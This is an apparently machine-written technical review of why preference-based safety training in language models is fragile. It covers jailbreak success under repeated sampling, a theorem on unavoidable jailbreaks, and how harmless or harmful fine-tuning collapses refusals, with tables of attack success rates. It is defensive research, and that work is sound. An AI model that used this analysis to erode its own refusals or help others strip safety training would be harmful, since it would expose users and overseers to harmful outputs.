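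Far more harm than that remained in their experiments. The strongest model in the main comparison, Nemotron-3-Super with 120 billion parameters, gave outputs labelled harmful on 24% of adversarial prompts with one query, 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. The rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model were 42%, 28% and 26%. Small leftover probabilities can't explain these numbers. Either the model complied almost every time on certain prompts, or the filter failed to recognise the safer reply, and both look more like the misjudged prompt in the worked example than the 0.17%. Dutt and colleagues used keyword rules both to choose among replies and to label harm, and they say the measured floors are not definitive lower bounds. The larger model's rate was still falling at the largest budget.

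A more basic problem with using support as a test of safety is that a softmax gives every token some probability, so *any* language model that samples from its full softmax output has every possible text in its support, however its developers trained it. Li and Liu (2026) therefore call strict support too weak a notion in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They propose *accessible support*, the behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of samples, search and training, as a diagnostic idea without a single agreed way to measure it. By this standard, the harmful reply in the worked example remains accessible at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1, at least by resampling the same prompt.

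Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, give a statistical account of what happens when the prompt changes as well. They split a prompt into a concept, which is what it asks about, and a query, which is how it asks. They assume that the concept alone fixes which replies are possible and that the query only changes their probabilities. They also assume that safety training leaves the harmful replies possible. An attacker may reword the query, and can thereby move the model's output probabilities by at most a distance ε. The chance that the attacker finds a jailbreak is then at least

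```
1 − γ_s · ( 1 − Φ(a_ε) )
```

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The number a_ε grows with ε and with the share of possible replies that are harmful. The chance is taken over the models that training might have produced, and γ_s measures how tightly those models cluster in the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach.

If a_ε = 3, then 1 − Φ is 0.00135. With γ_s = 10, the attacker succeeds at least 98.7% of the time, but with γ_s = 1,000 the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing. A model that refuses almost every time has tightly clustered outputs, and so a large γ_s, which means the theorem guarantees little about it unless the attacker can move its outputs a long way. The theorem's heading, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", overstates the result, which is that a model with modest safety training is exposed to a capable attacker.

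Su and colleagues also conclude that if the KL penalty preserves harmful replies by tying the model to the reference model, developers can change what they tie it to. In their version of DPO, the reference model sees each harmful prompt with an added instruction to follow ethical standards, while the model in training still sees the original. This lowers π_ref for harmful replies. If the instruction cuts the reference model's rate of harmful replies from 20% to 2%, the rate at the optimum falls from 0.17% to 0.014% when the reward gap is 5, and from 20% to 2% when the gap is zero.

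| | Starting SFT model | Standard DPO | Modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, average ASR | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| AdvBench, average ASR | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| MT-Bench helpfulness score (out of 10) | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests, and the averages cover eleven ways of making those requests. The optimiser stayed the same, so the improvement is evidence that the objective itself causes part of the weakness. But the improvement is fairly small, and the method adds protection only for prompts that another model labels as harmful.

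### Does reinforcement learning only redistribute?

The formula suggests, more broadly, that reinforcement learning only moves probability among behaviours the model already has. If so, safety training would also leave the old behaviours in place. Most of the evidence concerns problem-solving, where researchers measure *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training only redistributes probability, the trained model should do better at k = 1, but the original model should catch up once both have many attempts.

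Verma found roughly this in small-scale training. First-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026) report that earlier studies of mathematical reasoning reached the same conclusion, and they test whether it holds for agents that use tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL on 200 questions that require searching for information, then gave each model 64 attempts at each test problem. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the RL-trained model solved 81 out of 100 and the original solved 77. The RL-trained model solved five problems that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. SFT on the same 200 questions reduced the total to 73.

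A gain of five against a loss of one could easily be chance. On maths problems that the training did not cover, the trained model gained three and lost three. Adding the simpler search questions, where it again gained five and lost one, makes the result look a little stronger. But failing a problem 64 times doesn't show that a model can't solve it, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 64 attempts about half the time. Zhai and colleagues themselves explain the gain as a reweighting of strategies that the original model already had.

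*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in agents that search for knowledge. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new capabilities, but shifting probability among answers the original model could already produce can give the same pattern. Suppose a correct solution has a probability of 1% and a reward 5 higher than every other answer. At β = 1, the optimum raises that probability to 60%. The original model then has a 15% chance of finding the solution in sixteen attempts, while the trained model has an 84% chance in two.

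Whether training goes further seems to depend on what happens during the run. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied this in a small artificial world, using a method that compares groups of attempts at the same task and has no reference model by default. The outcome depended on how many groups were likely to contain a success with the new action. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about eight in every 1,000 groups of eight attempts will contain a success that training can reinforce. If one in a million succeeds, probably none will. Successes on different rules also strengthened one shared mechanism. The formula for separate prompts leaves out this effect of shared weights.

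There is strong evidence for the redistribution claim when training stays close to its reference model, but weak evidence that it holds for reinforcement learning in general. The claim also applies only partly to safety, because these experiments counted correct answers that became more common and did not measure how far training can suppress an unwanted reply.

### When one loss moves both replies

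Weights are shared between the two replies in a preference pair as well as between prompts. DPO trains on the margin between them, and Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that a growing margin can hide movement in the wrong direction. Let g_w be the gradient of the preferred reply's log-probability and g_l the gradient of the rejected reply's. After one small training step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

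```
preferred:   C · ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l )
rejected:    C · ( g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² )
```

C is a positive number that includes the step size. The inner product g_w·g_l measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and it appears in both lines. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement*. Three sets of illustrative numbers show the possible outcomes:

| ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w·g_l | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Margin |
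|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 1 | +3C | −8C | +11C |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1C | −4C | +3C |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4C | +1C | +3C |

The loss improves in every row. But in the second row both the refusal and the harmful reply become less likely, and in the third the harmful reply becomes more likely.

When training lowers the probability of both replies in a preference pair, other replies become more likely. Suppose a refusal falls from 80% to 40% and a harmful reply from 20% to 2%. The odds in favour of the refusal rise from 4:1 to 20:1, which counts as success, but 58% of the probability is now on replies outside the pair. Those replies may be harmless, or they may give the same harmful answer in different words.

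Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on preferences between summaries, and under DPO the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected summaries tended to fall. They traced the cause in GPT-2, using sentiment labels. The preferred reply became more likely when both replies were single words, but less likely when both ended with the same words after the point where they differed. A longer shared ending made the drop larger. Losses with an extra term that directly rewards the preferred reply avoided this drop.

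A flat refusal and a harmful answer share few words, so entanglement may be milder for such pairs than for two summaries of the same text. It probably matters more when both replies discuss the dangerous subject and only one is harmful. In either case, the loss constrains the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities but not their individual values, so the objective is underspecified even within a single training example.

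### The case that training generalises

Shared weights also support a more hopeful theory. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model trained on n prompts comes close to the optimum for the whole distribution those prompts were drawn from. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the gap in the objective shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of prompts halves it.

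They describe each prompt and reply by a fixed list of features φ(x, y), and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum θ*·φ(x, y). The model has the form of the exact optimum, with adjustable weights θ in place of the true ones. With β set to 1, the gradient of the training objective is

```
V(θ) · (θ* − θ)
```

V is a matrix measuring how much the features vary among the model's replies to the training prompts. The gradient is zero only when θ matches θ* in every direction in which those features vary. All such points have the same training score, so every local optimum is a global one. In this mathematical model, the literal claim that safety training gets stuck in an inferior solution is false.

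The theorem depends on *feature coverage*. For every possible prompt and reply, the feature list must be a combination of directions that vary in the training data, plus a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. So new prompts can combine familiar features in new ways, but they must contain almost nothing unfamiliar.

Suppose there are two features, one for harmful text and one for harmful actions taken through a connected tool, and the true reward penalises each by 5 points. The training prompts are all ordinary chat, so the action feature never varies and its weight stays at its starting value of zero. On a chat request, the learned reward gap between the harmless and harmful replies is the full 5 points, and the model gives the harmful reply 0.17% of the time. When the model runs as an agent and only the action is harmful, the learned gap is zero and the harmful reply returns to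 its pre-training rate of 20%. If 40% of a 5-point penalty comes from the text and 60% from the action, the learned gap is 2 points and the rate is 3.3%. Adding more chat prompts would not change these rates, because the action feature still would not vary.

A shift in prompts or setting breaks feature coverage in this way, because the remainder stops shrinking as the dataset grows. The theorem also bounds an average over prompts like those in training, so it gives no guarantee if a kind of prompt that was rare in training and handled badly becomes common in use. It doesn't cover changes to the weights after training.

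The guarantee is loose even without a shift. Its constant grows when the features vary little among the trained model's replies, as they do once a model nearly always refuses. In the two-reply example, training reduces the variance from 0.16 to 0.0017. For stochastic gradient training, the proof requires about n⁴ steps to match the n^(−1/2) rate, or 10¹⁶ steps for 10,000 prompts. Li and colleagues tested the predicted rates only in simulations with 24 and 32 features.

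The theory's most important assumption for safety is that training uses the true reward for every reply. It therefore doesn't cover the prompt on which the reward model misses the harm. Li and colleagues warn that applying their guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for a wrong reward model could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

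## Do preference-trained models sit in sharp minima?

Two models with the same training loss can differ greatly in how much a small change to their weights damages them. If preference training tends to end at points that are sensitive to such changes, that would help explain why a little further training brings harmful replies back, and training towards flatter points should make refusals last longer. Yang and colleagues developed ShaPO to train models towards flatter points. They found that the preference loss is sensitive to changes in a small set of weights. But curvature fell during preference training, and most of the safety improvement in their experiments came from changing the loss, with a smaller part from flattening.

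### Training against the worst nearby weights

ShaPO builds on *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, give its objective in this form:

```
min over θ  [  max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ  of  L(θ + ε)  ]
```

Here ε is a change to the weights and ρ is the largest size it may have. Finding the worst change exactly would take too much compute, so SAM uses an approximation that takes two passes. The first pass computes the gradient and moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The second computes the gradient at the new point and uses it to update the original weights.

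Both valleys in the toy landscape have a floor of 0.10, so the ordinary training objective does not favour either one. With ρ = 0.2, the SAM objective favours the wide valley. It would do so even if the narrow valley's floor dropped to zero, because the worst nearby loss there would be 0.16, still above the 0.11 in the wide valley.

Luo and colleagues also give a reason to expect high curvature to cause problems in DPO. In a simplified model where only the output layer learns, they split the gap between the model's probabilities and a training reply into separate directions, each with its own curvature λ. A step towards the preferred reply multiplies the gap in each direction by roughly 1 − cλ, where c depends on the step size and the size of the features. A step away from the rejected reply multiplies it by roughly 1 + cλ, so the gap widens fastest where the curvature is highest. With c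 = 0.1, twenty such steps multiply the gap by 2.7 at λ = 0.5 but by only 1.1 at λ = 0.05.

The probability taken from the rejected reply then goes to whatever reply the model already favoured, and the preferred reply may lose probability too, as Yuan and colleagues observed. SAM adds a correction proportional to λ² that slows this growth. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of the preferred replies. Those tests used only summaries and answers to questions, so they don't show whether the same correction makes refusals more robust.

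ShaPO restricts SAM's uphill step to the weights most closely tied to safety. To find them, Yang and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates safe from unsafe replies using the activity in the model's final layer. The probe gives a direction in the model's internal space, and each neuron has a fixed output vector in that space. ShaPO treats the 1% of neurons whose vectors align best with the probe's direction as safety-critical. It takes a sharpness-aware step once every five training steps, and the update that follows the uphill step changes all the weights, not only the selected ones.

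The choice of such a small set rests on the finding that perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen in this way, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in the preference loss. Randomly chosen sets of the same size accounted for much less. This is good evidence that the sensitivity is concentrated, but it doesn't show how large the total increase was. The measurement is also of the loss on preference pairs, which can rise a good deal before a refusal turns into a harmful reply.

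### How far can the weights move?

Yang and colleagues convert curvature into a safe radius. At a minimum the slope is zero, so moving the weights a distance δ raises the loss by at most about ½λδ², where λ is the largest curvature. Suppose the model becomes unsafe once its loss passes a threshold τ. If L is the loss at the trained weights, the model stays below the threshold up to a distance of

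```
δ  =  √( 2(τ − L) / λ )
```

The largest curvature along the safety-critical weights was 14.95 after DPO and 6.25 after ShaPO. With a slack τ − L of 0.5, the radius is 0.26 for DPO and 0.40 for ShaPO, so ShaPO's is about 1.55 times as large. This ratio is the same whenever both models have equal slack.

The formula also applies only where the slope is zero, and preference training often stops before that point. If the loss still had a slope of 2 in the worst direction, the two radii would be 0.16 and 0.19, so flattening would widen the safe region by a factor of only 1.2. No one has measured the threshold either. The ShaPO experiments tested the finished models on new prompts but did not test how far their weights could move before refusals failed.

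The curvature and safety results for Llama 3 8B were as follows. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model rated the reply safer than the dataset's preferred reply.

| Training | Largest curvature | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.23 | 42.8% |
| DPO | 14.95 | 69.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 9.50 | 82.5% |
| ShaPO | 6.25 | 85.5% |

Curvature was highest before preference training, and ordinary DPO reduced it by about 40%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training drives a model into a sharp minimum, though DPO may still leave the model sharper than it needs to be.

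Some of the decline may also follow from the form of the DPO loss. The loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the margin by which the model favours the preferred reply. Its second derivative is σ(m)·(1 − σ(m)), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.045 at a margin of 3. A model that separates its training pairs by larger margins therefore sits on a flatter part of the loss, whatever the rest of the landscape looks like. ShaPO produced the largest margins of the methods tested, which may partly explain its low curvature.

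### Flattening or a different loss?

Dr.DPO, in the third row, belongs to a family of *robust preference losses*, which deal with weaknesses in the data. It contains no sharpness term. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the collected pairs, while *distributionally robust* DPO minimises the highest average loss among all datasets within a set distance of the collected one.

For example, suppose 90% of the pairs use standard English and have a loss of 0.2, while 10% use slang and have a loss of 1.0. The ordinary average is 0.28. If the allowed distance lets the share of slang rise to 30%, the worst-case average is 0.44, and training puts more weight on reducing the loss on slang. Dr.DPO applies the robust approach to unreliable labels. Its loss gives less weight to a pair that the model ranks strongly against its label, because the label may be wrong.

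It matters which of these losses ShaPO was built on. Yang and colleagues do not name the base loss behind the main results for ShaPO-T, the version without a reward model, but their comparisons rule out plain DPO. With flattening applied to the DPO loss, 27.3% of Llama 3 8B's replies to prompts like the training data were harmful, compared with 2.8% in the main results. For ShaPO-R, the version with a reward model, the main scores on these prompts match those of a run that used Dr.DPO.

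The curvature of 6.25 is for the headline ShaPO-T model. If that model also used Dr.DPO, its curvature should be compared with Dr.DPO's 9.50. Flattening would then widen the radius by a factor of 1.23, and the remaining factor of 1.25 would come from the change from DPO to Dr.DPO.

The ablations, which add or remove one component at a time, separate these effects more clearly. All figures below are attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, as scored by the same automatic judge.

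| Training | Prompts like the training data | Four unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.6% | 28.8% |
| DPO, flattening random neurons | 26.9% | 28.6% |
| DPO, flattening all weights | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| DPO, flattening safety-critical neurons | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| DPO with reward model | 18.4% | 17.3% |
| DPO with reward model and flattening | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| Dr.DPO | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Dr.DPO with reward model | 3.4% | 2.3% |
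| Dr.DPO with reward model and flattening | 1.1% | 1.3% |

With the DPO loss, selective flattening lowered the rate on unfamiliar benchmarks by 2.5 percentage points, while replacing DPO with Dr.DPO lowered it by 25 points. Flattening only the safety-critical neurons beat flattening everything by half a point, but there is only one figure for each setting, so the difference could easily be chance.

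Flattening does better in the last two rows, where it removed about two-fifths of the remaining harmful replies. This is useful for a developer who already has a good loss, although the absolute change was only about one point. Training Llama 3 8B also took longer, at 89 minutes with ShaPO-T compared with 46 minutes with DPO.

These results are weaker evidence of brittleness than they first appear. The theory concerns models that look safe on their training data and fail elsewhere, but the DPO model gave harmful replies to about a quarter of both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Dr.DPO did slightly better on the unfamiliar benchmarks than on familiar prompts. A simpler explanation for DPO's poor result is that it had not learned the preferences well at these settings. All the methods used the same learning rate and β, so longer DPO runs and runs with a higher learning rate would help test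 this explanation.

Not all robust losses help, either. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, averaged over two judges, 22.9% of replies were harmful after DPO training. One noise-aware variant, rDPO, reduced this to 4.0%, but another, cDPO, raised it to 30.7%.

Yang and colleagues also tested robustness to bad data by reversing up to 40% of the preference labels. ShaPO-R kept the highest win rate throughout. However, its reward model was trained on uncorrupted judgements from the same family of data, which gave ShaPO-R correct information that the other methods lacked. The result is therefore better evidence for adding a reliable second signal than for seeking flat minima.

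### A wide basin with narrow directions

A more direct way to test for sharpness is to change a finished model's weights and see how its refusals change. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* for four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. They moved each model's weights step by step along random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and gave the model 80 harmful requests at each step.

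Safety stayed almost constant within some distance of the trained weights, then collapsed abruptly beyond it. Peng and colleagues call the region before the collapse the *safety basin*. They were surprised that it was flat, because fine-tuning breaks refusals easily, which had suggested that an aligned model might sit in a sharp minimum. Scores on general-knowledge tests instead peaked at the trained weights and declined gradually with distance.

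The experiment counted any reply without a refusal phrase as harmful, so a model that produced gibberish would also have looked unsafe. Peng and colleagues checked for this and found that the models still wrote fluently when their attack success rate was high. They also found wider basins in larger models.

The VISAGE score summarises a basin by averaging 100 minus the attack success rate over random changes of up to half the size of each layer's weights. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. The score is meant to predict how well safety will survive fine-tuning, but the comparison behind it covers only these two models. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful replies to 85.2% of requests and Vicuna to 89.2%. Llama 2 did slightly better, as predicted, but a wide basin clearly did little to protect either model.

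The basin's width also depends on the prompt, not just the weights. One Mistral model scored 74.1 with its default system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) and 20.8 without it, though its weights were the same in both tests.

Vicuna was trained to imitate example conversations and had no preference training. Without its system prompt, it became safer after small random changes to its weights. Its trained weights were therefore not a local optimum for safety in that setting, although they may have been one for the training loss. Small random changes also stopped some jailbreak prompts that worked on the original Llama 2 and Vicuna models. Those attacks depended on the models' exact weights, though the Llama 2 result rests on only six prompts.

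Random directions are a poor guide to the steepest ones. Suppose a model has a million weights, and the loss has a curvature of 100 in ten independent directions and zero in all the others. The average curvature in a random direction is 10 × 100 / 1,000,000, or 0.001. By the radius formula, the model could move about 300 times as far in a typical direction as in one of the ten. A basin can therefore look very wide in random tests even if the loss rises steeply in a few directions close to the trained weights.

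In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the direction from a base model to its safety-trained version with the directions in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far along the first direction, but safety broke down quickly along the others. The safe region is therefore long and thin, which they call a *narrow safety basin*.

Their explanation of what makes a direction dangerous, that it is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, is less convincing. Random directions are almost perpendicular too, and Peng and colleagues found a wide basin in those directions, so being perpendicular cannot be what makes a change harmful. The harmful directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 with the alignment direction, where zero means exactly perpendicular, and random directions had a similarity of 0.0085.

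*AsFT* penalises weight changes outside the alignment direction during later fine-tuning. Across datasets with up to 20% harmful examples, it cut the average share of unsafe outputs from 21.5% to 4.1% without reducing accuracy on the new task. This improvement may come partly from keeping the weights close to where they started. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that harmless data can narrow the basin too, and that how much it does so depends on which examples a developer uses.

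Pretraining may set some of the basin's width before safety training begins. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a broad basin of basic abilities that forms during pretraining, and smaller basins inside it that later training creates for skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. A later version of the paper, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, reports that larger models tolerate more random change.

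Chen and colleagues also widened the basin while pretraining a 127-million-parameter model, so the basin's width is not fixed. It is an open question whether the same technique would widen the safety basin of a model with billions of parameters. The link they draw between a wide basin and robustness to changed inputs is only heuristic.

### Problems with measuring flatness

As in the tiny network with weights a and b, rescaling a model's weights can change its curvature without changing what it does. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged, but can make the largest curvature arbitrarily large. Another common definition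 of flatness is the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, and by that definition every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat.

The safe radius changes too. In the tiny network, it is about 70 times smaller for the sharper version than for the flatter one, although the two behave identically. Changing each weight by a percentage of its size avoids this problem, because increasing both weights by 1% takes ab from 1 to 1.0201 in either version.

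Peng and colleagues scaled their random changes to each layer for this reason. ShaPO's curvature figures have no such correction, but the objection matters less there because all four models share a starting point and training changed their weights only slightly. It would matter much more if we compared, say, a Llama model with a Qwen model.

Even a consistent measure of flatness may not identify the solutions that generalise to new data. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three cases in two-layer networks. In the first, the flattest solutions provably generalise. In the second, some of the flattest solutions do not generalise, and neither do the ones that sharpness-aware training finds. In the third, some of the flattest solutions do not generalise, but sharpness-aware training still finds ones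 that do, so something other than flatness must explain its success. Therefore, if ShaPO improved safety, that would not prove that flatness caused the improvement.

A model in a flat minimum tolerates small changes to its weights, but this doesn't by itself show that it tolerates changes to its prompts. In a linear model, which multiplies an input x by a weight w, raising x by 10% has the same effect as raising w by 10%, so a model that tolerates one change also tolerates the other. For deep networks, *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) proves that flatness protects a model against small changes to the inputs where it is measured, but not against larger ones.

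Their formula for a single input shows why. For the final layer of weights w, the sharpness is

```
‖w‖²  ·  Σ_j ŷ_j(1 − ŷ_j)  ·  ‖φ‖²
```

where ŷ_j is the probability that the model gives to answer j, and φ is the list of features it has computed from the input. With two possible answers, the middle term is 0.5 when the model is undecided and about 0.02 when it is 99% sure. It makes no difference whether the answer is right. In experiments on image classifiers, Walter and colleagues found that deliberately altered images often ended up in large, flat regions where the model was confidently wrong.

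They chose images partly because an image can change smoothly and text cannot, so the result may not carry over exactly to language models. But the formula suggests the same could happen in a language model. A model that confidently complies with a reworded harmful request could be in a very flat region at that prompt, and lowering the curvature there would make the harmful reply more stable.

### Does path dependence reveal separate optima?

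If a preference objective has several optima, the path training takes could determine where it ends. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, tested DPO for abrupt changes and for this path dependence, also called *hysteresis*. Pollanen first swept β over 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three 7-billion-parameter base models. Each run started from a fresh copy of the base model and lasted 200 steps, with four preference pairs per step.

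Fourteen short probes then compared the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers in logic, arithmetic, formatting, negation and resistance to false claims. A positive score means the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. None of the probes measured refusals of harmful requests.

In the main run on Mistral-7B, the logic score was positive only at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. It was slightly negative at 0.009 and clearly negative at both ends of the range. Pollanen describes this as a phase transition, but such a narrow band of positive scores is hard to tell from noise around zero. The three scores were only 0.16, 0.04 and 0.15, while the standard deviation between random seeds at a nearby β was about 0.13, and each score averages just three questions. Llama 2's logic score showed no comparable jump, and Qwen 1.5 changed smoothly.

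The hysteresis test compared two routes to β = 0.01 on Mistral-7B, with five seeds each. One group trained at 0.01 for 200 steps. The other trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for another 200. The second group ended with worse scores on the reported probes:

| Probe | 0.01 only | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Formatting | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
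| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

A rank-based test on the logic scores gave p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs. The drop was therefore consistent, but the sample was very small.

The bigger problem is that the second group trained for twice as long. The extra training might have caused the decline regardless of β, and a third group with 400 steps at β = 0.01 would have tested this. It is also unclear what the higher β does. Pollanen treats it as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, but in the DPO derivation a larger β ties the model more closely to the reference model. Pollanen later suggests that this tie may dominate at high values of β.

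Even if a better-controlled experiment confirmed the effect, it wouldn't establish separate optima, because 200 steps may be too few for either group to have converged. An underspecified objective would also produce path dependence without any barrier. In the toy landscape with the extra weight v, two runs can both reach w = 4 but keep different values of v because they took different paths.

To tell these cases apart, researchers could continue training both groups at β = 0.01 until the loss stopped falling, then check whether the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If it stayed flat, the runs would have reached different parts of one valley. Even if it rose, a curved path might still connect them without a rise in loss.

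## Why can harmless fine-tuning weaken safety training?

Further training on harmless material, such as maths lessons, can weaken a chat model's refusals, and so can a developer's own DPO stage. Training on harmful examples targets refusals directly, unlike training on maths lessons. Qi and colleagues reported, in their work on shallow alignment, that a few gradient steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

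*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the curvature of a new task's loss bends training towards the directions safety depends on. This would explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety even if safety depends on only a few directions among billions, which training on an unrelated task should otherwise almost never touch. A rival account, *elasticity*, attributes the weakening to the far larger volume of pretraining data. Neither account requires preference training to have found a bad optimum, and the evidence for each is weaker than its theorem suggests.

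### Why an unrelated update should miss

Springer and colleagues divide safety into skills, each with a set of ideal replies. The safety loss on a skill is the fall in the average log-probability of those replies since fine-tuning began. Near the starting weights θ*, they approximate it by

```
½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ
```

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, and F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the replies change when the weights move in each direction. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the most sensitive directions.

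Suppose the update has length η and points in a random direction. If there are n weights and d sensitive directions, on average only d/n of the update's squared length falls along them. The expected safety loss is η²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 8 billion weights, and its safety loss has a curvature of 100 in each of 1,000 directions and zero in the rest. A random update of length 1 would raise the safety loss by about 0.000006 on average. An update of the same length along one of those 1,000 directions would raise it by 50, or 8 million times as much.

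Fine-tuning updates follow the gradient of the new task, so they are not random. But if the task has nothing to do with safety, it seems reasonable to start by modeling the update as a random direction, which would do almost no damage to safety training.

### How curvature could steer training into safety

The *Alignment Instability Condition* (AIC) is a set of three properties that, according to Springer and colleagues, together make the damage inevitable:

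- Nearly all of F's curvature lies in a few directions, and it is sharp in each of them.
- The first fine-tuning gradient almost entirely avoids those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later updates into them.

The third property does the work. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the Hessian of that loss. If training follows the slope continuously for a time t (roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size), the weights move by

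```
θ(t) − θ*  ≈  −t·g  +  (t²/2)·H·g
```

The first term is the initial direction, which avoids the sensitive directions. The second is the change in direction as the weights move to places with a different slope. The AIC requires the part of H·g in the sensitive directions, weighted by their sharpness, to have a length of at least γ. The weighted drift is then at least about γt²/2, and because the safety loss is half the square of that drift, it is at least about

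```
½ · (γt²/2)²  =  γ²t⁴/8
```

A model with two weights shows how harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Let u be a weight for the new task and s a weight for safety, both starting at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −u + u·s, and the safety loss is 5s². At the start, the fine-tuning loss slopes only along u, so training increases u without changing s. As u grows, the loss also slopes along s, and s starts to fall. After a short training time t, u is about t and s is about −t²/2. The safety loss is then about 1.25t⁴, which is 0.000125 at t = 0.1 and 16 times larger, 0.002, at t = 0.2.

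Under the fourth-power law, the safety loss grows slowly at first. If training had pushed s directly at the same speed, the loss at t = 0.1 would have been 0.05, or 400 times as large. A developer watching the drifting model would see almost no change at first and then a rapid decline, which is why Springer and colleagues offer the law as an explanation of sudden safety failures.

### What the t⁴ law leaves open

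The argument assumes that the model starts out optimal for every safety skill, giving exactly the ideal probabilities to every reply. Without this assumption, the safety loss may have a nonzero slope at the start, and fine-tuning could raise or lower the loss in direct proportion to t. An appendix weakens the assumption but still requires the slope to be zero. The theorem therefore starts with a model already at a local optimum for safety, so it can't show that safety training stopped at a poor one.

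The mathematics also doesn't depend on preference training. A "skill" can be any behaviour with a set of ideal replies, whether the model learned it through DPO, RLHF or imitation, so the same mathematics would apply to a model that forgot French while being fine-tuned on chemistry.

The law also holds only early in training, while the approximation above is accurate. It can fail at the very beginning too, if the first gradient has even a small component in the sensitive directions, because that component causes drift directly before the curvature has much effect. In the two-weight model, an initial slope of 0.05 along s would cause more drift than the curvature until t = 0.1.

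The proof also has a gap. The approximation to the safety loss has an error that can grow as t³, which for small t is larger than t⁴ (ten times as large at t = 0.1), so the error could cancel the whole bound. The t⁴ rate is still plausible, because the loss can't grow faster than that at the start if the first update leaves the probabilities of the safe replies unchanged to first order. But those probabilities also curve along the original straight path, by an amount of the same order as the drift, and this could add to the damage or offset it. The t⁴ law is therefore better read as a possible outcome than as a guaranteed minimum.

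Springer and colleagues tested two small models, training either all their weights or only small LoRA matrices. A judge model scored replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
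| 100 general instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 pieces of bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 openly harmful replies | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

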